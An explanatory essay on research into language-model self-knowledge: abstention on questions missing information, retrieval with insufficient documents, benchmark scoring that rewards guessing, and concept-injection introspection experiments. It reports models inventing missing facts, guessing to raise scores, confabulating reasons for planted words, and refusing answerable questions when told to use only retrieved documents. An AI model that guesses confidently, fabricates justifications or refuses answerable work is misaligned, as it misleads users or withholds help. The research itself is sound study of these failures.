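Researchers can't look inside Paul's mind to see whether it held some trace of doubt when he rated a wrong answer at 75%. They can come closer with a language model, a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can answer questions in ordinary language. As it works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record and change these, so they can check what the model writes about itself against what is happening inside it. Calling its answers "reports" doesn't imply that it is conscious.

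### Questions with a piece missing

Suppose someone writes that their dog was prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some lacked a necessary detail, as this one does, while others contained a false premise or asked about something nobody knows. A model counted as abstaining if it declined to give a definite answer, for example by pointing out what was missing.

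The models usually abstained on questions whose answers nobody knows, but did much worse on the other kinds of question. On one set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have. Size made little difference in the one model family where the researchers compared sizes.

Ignorance of the subject can't fully explain these failures. The researchers made some of the questions by removing the information given before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A system that can solve the full problem has the knowledge needed to detect that a number is missing.

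Kirichenko and colleagues also studied reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two of these abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from, and they often invented the missing information. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, it got more of the answerable questions right but became no better at abstaining, and on one set of questions it got worse at it. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

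The written steps often contained doubts that the final answer left out. But some models also write doubts about questions they can answer, so treating every doubt as a warning would cause false alarms. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores whether a model detects a missing condition separately from whether it abstains. Similarly, people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong felt a little less sure of their answer but gave it anyway.

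The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and its figures may not hold for the much stronger models released since. The effect of reasoning may also depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models got better at abstaining on underspecified tasks when they were rewarded for reasoning efficiently.

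When a premise is missing, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) favours asking for it or giving a conditional answer over refusing. For the dog, a model could ask her weight or say that the dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Asking matters most when the other person doesn't know what is relevant. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people without a lawyer may leave out a fact because they don't realise it matters.

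### Documents that lack the answer

Companies often have a model answer questions from documents found by a search program. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the documents sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if the documents also included the fact that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

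The researchers compared how often models declined to answer with and without documents.

| | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this drop was justified, since many of the documents contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents at all may make a model more confident. Young children who had seen several toys made a similar mistake when they thought they knew which one was in the box.

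Yet when researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one example, it correctly judged whether the documents contained enough information in 93% of 115 difficult cases. So a model can often make this judgement but fail to apply it when it answers. Readers with half the arguments about the school merger couldn't make the same judgement when researchers asked about their information, probably because they had no list of the arguments they should have seen, whereas a model can look for a particular fact in the documents.

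Models can also answer correctly when the documents are insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that 35% to 62% of answers were right in such cases, depending on the model and the questions, because the models had learned the fact in training, worked it out or guessed correctly.

Instructions can make a model too cautious. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that had to answer only from the documents it received. When these were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without the documents or that instruction, it answered about 84% of the questions correctly. For example, it replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the team that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for. That reply was accurate about the documents, but the model could name the team without them.

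Misleading documents cause the opposite problem. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced a passage containing the right answer with a plausible wrong one and added four passages with no answer. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. These models were in much the same position as the honking driver, since the information they had seemed to settle the question and nothing else available to them contradicted it.

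### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions. They argue that most tests give a model no credit for answering "I don't know", so guessing raises its score and developers end up with models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that developers train models on people's ratings, and that people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

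Paul's answers from the earlier example show how the best strategy depends on the scoring. He was right on 54 of the 60 answers he was more sure of and on 16 of the other 40.

| | One point for each right answer | The same, minus one point for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paul answers everything | 70 | 40 |
| Paul leaves out the 40 he is less sure of | 54 | 48 |

If a wrong answer costs c points and an answer has a chance p of being right, answering is worthwhile when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, or

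p > c / (1 + c)

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, a model raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, the chance has to be above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of existing tests to change their scoring, because a few extra tests that reward honesty would have little influence while the main ones reward guessing.

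New scoring helps only if the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Ruth, who was 70% sure of everything, would score 40 under the new rule if she answered every question and nothing if she answered none, and she has no basis for choosing which to leave out. Kalai and colleagues also argue that if a model can't distinguish false statements from facts, ordinary training will lead it to produce some false ones. That explanation of errors is close to the view that a gap leaves nothing to notice, whereas their argument about scoring allows for a model that registers its uncertainty and answers anyway.

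The scoring argument explains less about people than about models, though it resembles the idea that people overrate themselves to look competent. The readers of the school article had nothing to gain by calling their information adequate, and in other studies, paying people to be accurate didn't remove their overestimates. A student who guesses in an exam may also know she is guessing, in which case her answer isn't a report that she knows.

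### Planted thoughts

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities for their answers to multiple-choice questions when the questions were in the right format. They also found that models could learn to predict whether they would know an answer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that this doesn't have to involve introspection. In an earlier study, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's mechanism for judging whether it knew about a person or thing appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about them. If so, a model might treat a name as known and then produce a wrong fact about it. A student who recognises every term on the syllabus but can't explain them could make a similar mistake. Such a mechanism could also signal ignorance before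 a search had failed, as the monitoring view suggests the mind does, so the finding doesn't clearly favour that view or the view that confidence comes from cues.

To test introspection more directly, Lindsey planted concepts in models made by Anthropic, Lindsey's employer. For the concept "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model had to report the thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own writing.

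Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. In one failed trial, with "ocean" planted, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything. The planted patterns also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so it wasn't simply becoming more agreeable.

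In that question, Lindsey had told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Models, like people, reported less in response to a general question than to a specific one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The model usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. When Lindsey had also planted "bread" in the model's activations before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model seems to have checked its reply against an earlier internal state, which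 is closer to introspection than inventing a reason from nothing. But the check gave the wrong answer because Lindsey had tampered with that state.

### What the models detected

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether Lindsey's models had noticed a change to their activations or only that something was unusual, since both were always true together in those trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they planted nothing but told the model in its instructions that it was obsessed with some concept. They had no access to the inner workings of Lindsey's models, so they used other companies' models, which anyone can download and alter.

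Two of these, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, could often detect planted concepts, but they also often reported one when only the instructions had changed. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell changed instructions from planted concepts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number rose too high, without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

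They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple statistical programs given only the input text did as well as the models. By Nisbett and Wilson's test, those results don't show self-knowledge, because an outsider could have matched them.

A general alarm could still help someone decide whether to go ahead, as tingling fingers help a pilot short of oxygen. But it would be little help to the honking driver, whose view of the road looked entirely normal.

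Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found less ability than Lindsey or Singh and colleagues did. Ferrara altered the activations of eight fairly small models and asked them whether anything had changed. Someone using their answers to tell an altered run from an unaltered one would have been right about 50.07% of the time, which is the same as guessing.

However, the activations did contain this information in the two models where Ferrara checked. A simple program reading them could tell whether they had been altered 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in the other. Another model, which researchers had trained to report such changes, correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. A further model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after a change. Its confidence carried information missing from its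 direct answer, as did the gaze of the young children who looked longer at the confident faces when they were right.

Ferrara's results don't refute Lindsey's, because the models were much smaller and the changes were different. They do show that a signal may be present even when a model doesn't report it. So the fact that people say they know enough doesn't by itself show that a gap leaves nothing to notice.

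### Describing one's own decisions

Models do better at describing how they choose. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights that models reported giving to different attributes with the weights they actually used, as Morris and colleagues had done with people. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices by 100 imaginary decision-makers, including Macbeth shopping for a flat. They gave each decision-maker random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, so the models couldn't guess the weights from what most people like. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

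The researchers inferred from new choices how heavily the models actually weighed each attribute. They asked the models to report these weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't look back at their choices. Later they trained the models on examples of accurate reports and tested them on other decision-makers.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
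|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had never seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training on accurate reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

After training on reports, the models were nearly as accurate as people choosing homes. The improvement also extended to preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, though a model could do quite well on those by reporting what most people would want.

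Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. In learning to choose by certain weights, the models may also have learned to describe those weights without ever examining a decision. As in the human study, the researchers supplied all the attributes, so the results don't show whether a model would notice a missing one.

Researchers have also compared models' predictions about themselves with other models' predictions about them. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, for example, a particular word in a reply they hadn't yet written. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, although a model that did well on one task didn't necessarily do well on another. Other researchers, whom Lindsey cites, suggest the less interesting explanation that models are best at predicting models similar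 to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself.

### Mixed results and what they say about people

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, finds no simple overall answer. Models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is generally weak to moderate, though in small studies some predicted the results of American football games better than people did. Models are often overconfident, but not on every task. They predict their own success better than chance, but their predictions don't improve as a task becomes familiar. Larger models tend to monitor themselves better. In some tests, reasoning at length made models more accurate but worse at judging their own accuracy.

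Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than three-quarters of the ratings fell on just three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was about 0.62 to 0.92 when models stated their confidence in words or numbers, and about 0.85 to 1.05 in another study, which calculated confidence from the models' internal probabilities. The studies used different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap, but the gap fits Ferrara's finding that models carry information missing from their reports.

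Gemini 1.5 Pro could often detect a gap in a question and still answer as if there were none, so a thinker can make this mistake without being unable to detect the gap. But these results can't show that people fail for the same reason. Models learn from text that people wrote, so an overconfident phrase may be a copy of a human habit and not independent evidence of how confidence arises. A question that leaves out the dog's weight is also visibly incomplete, while the arguments about the school merger seemed complete to people who had read only half of them.

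Plunkett and colleagues could correct their models' reports during training because they had chosen the right weights themselves. Nobody can correct the revising student this way when she says that a page feels easy because she understands it, since nobody has a record of what produced the feeling.
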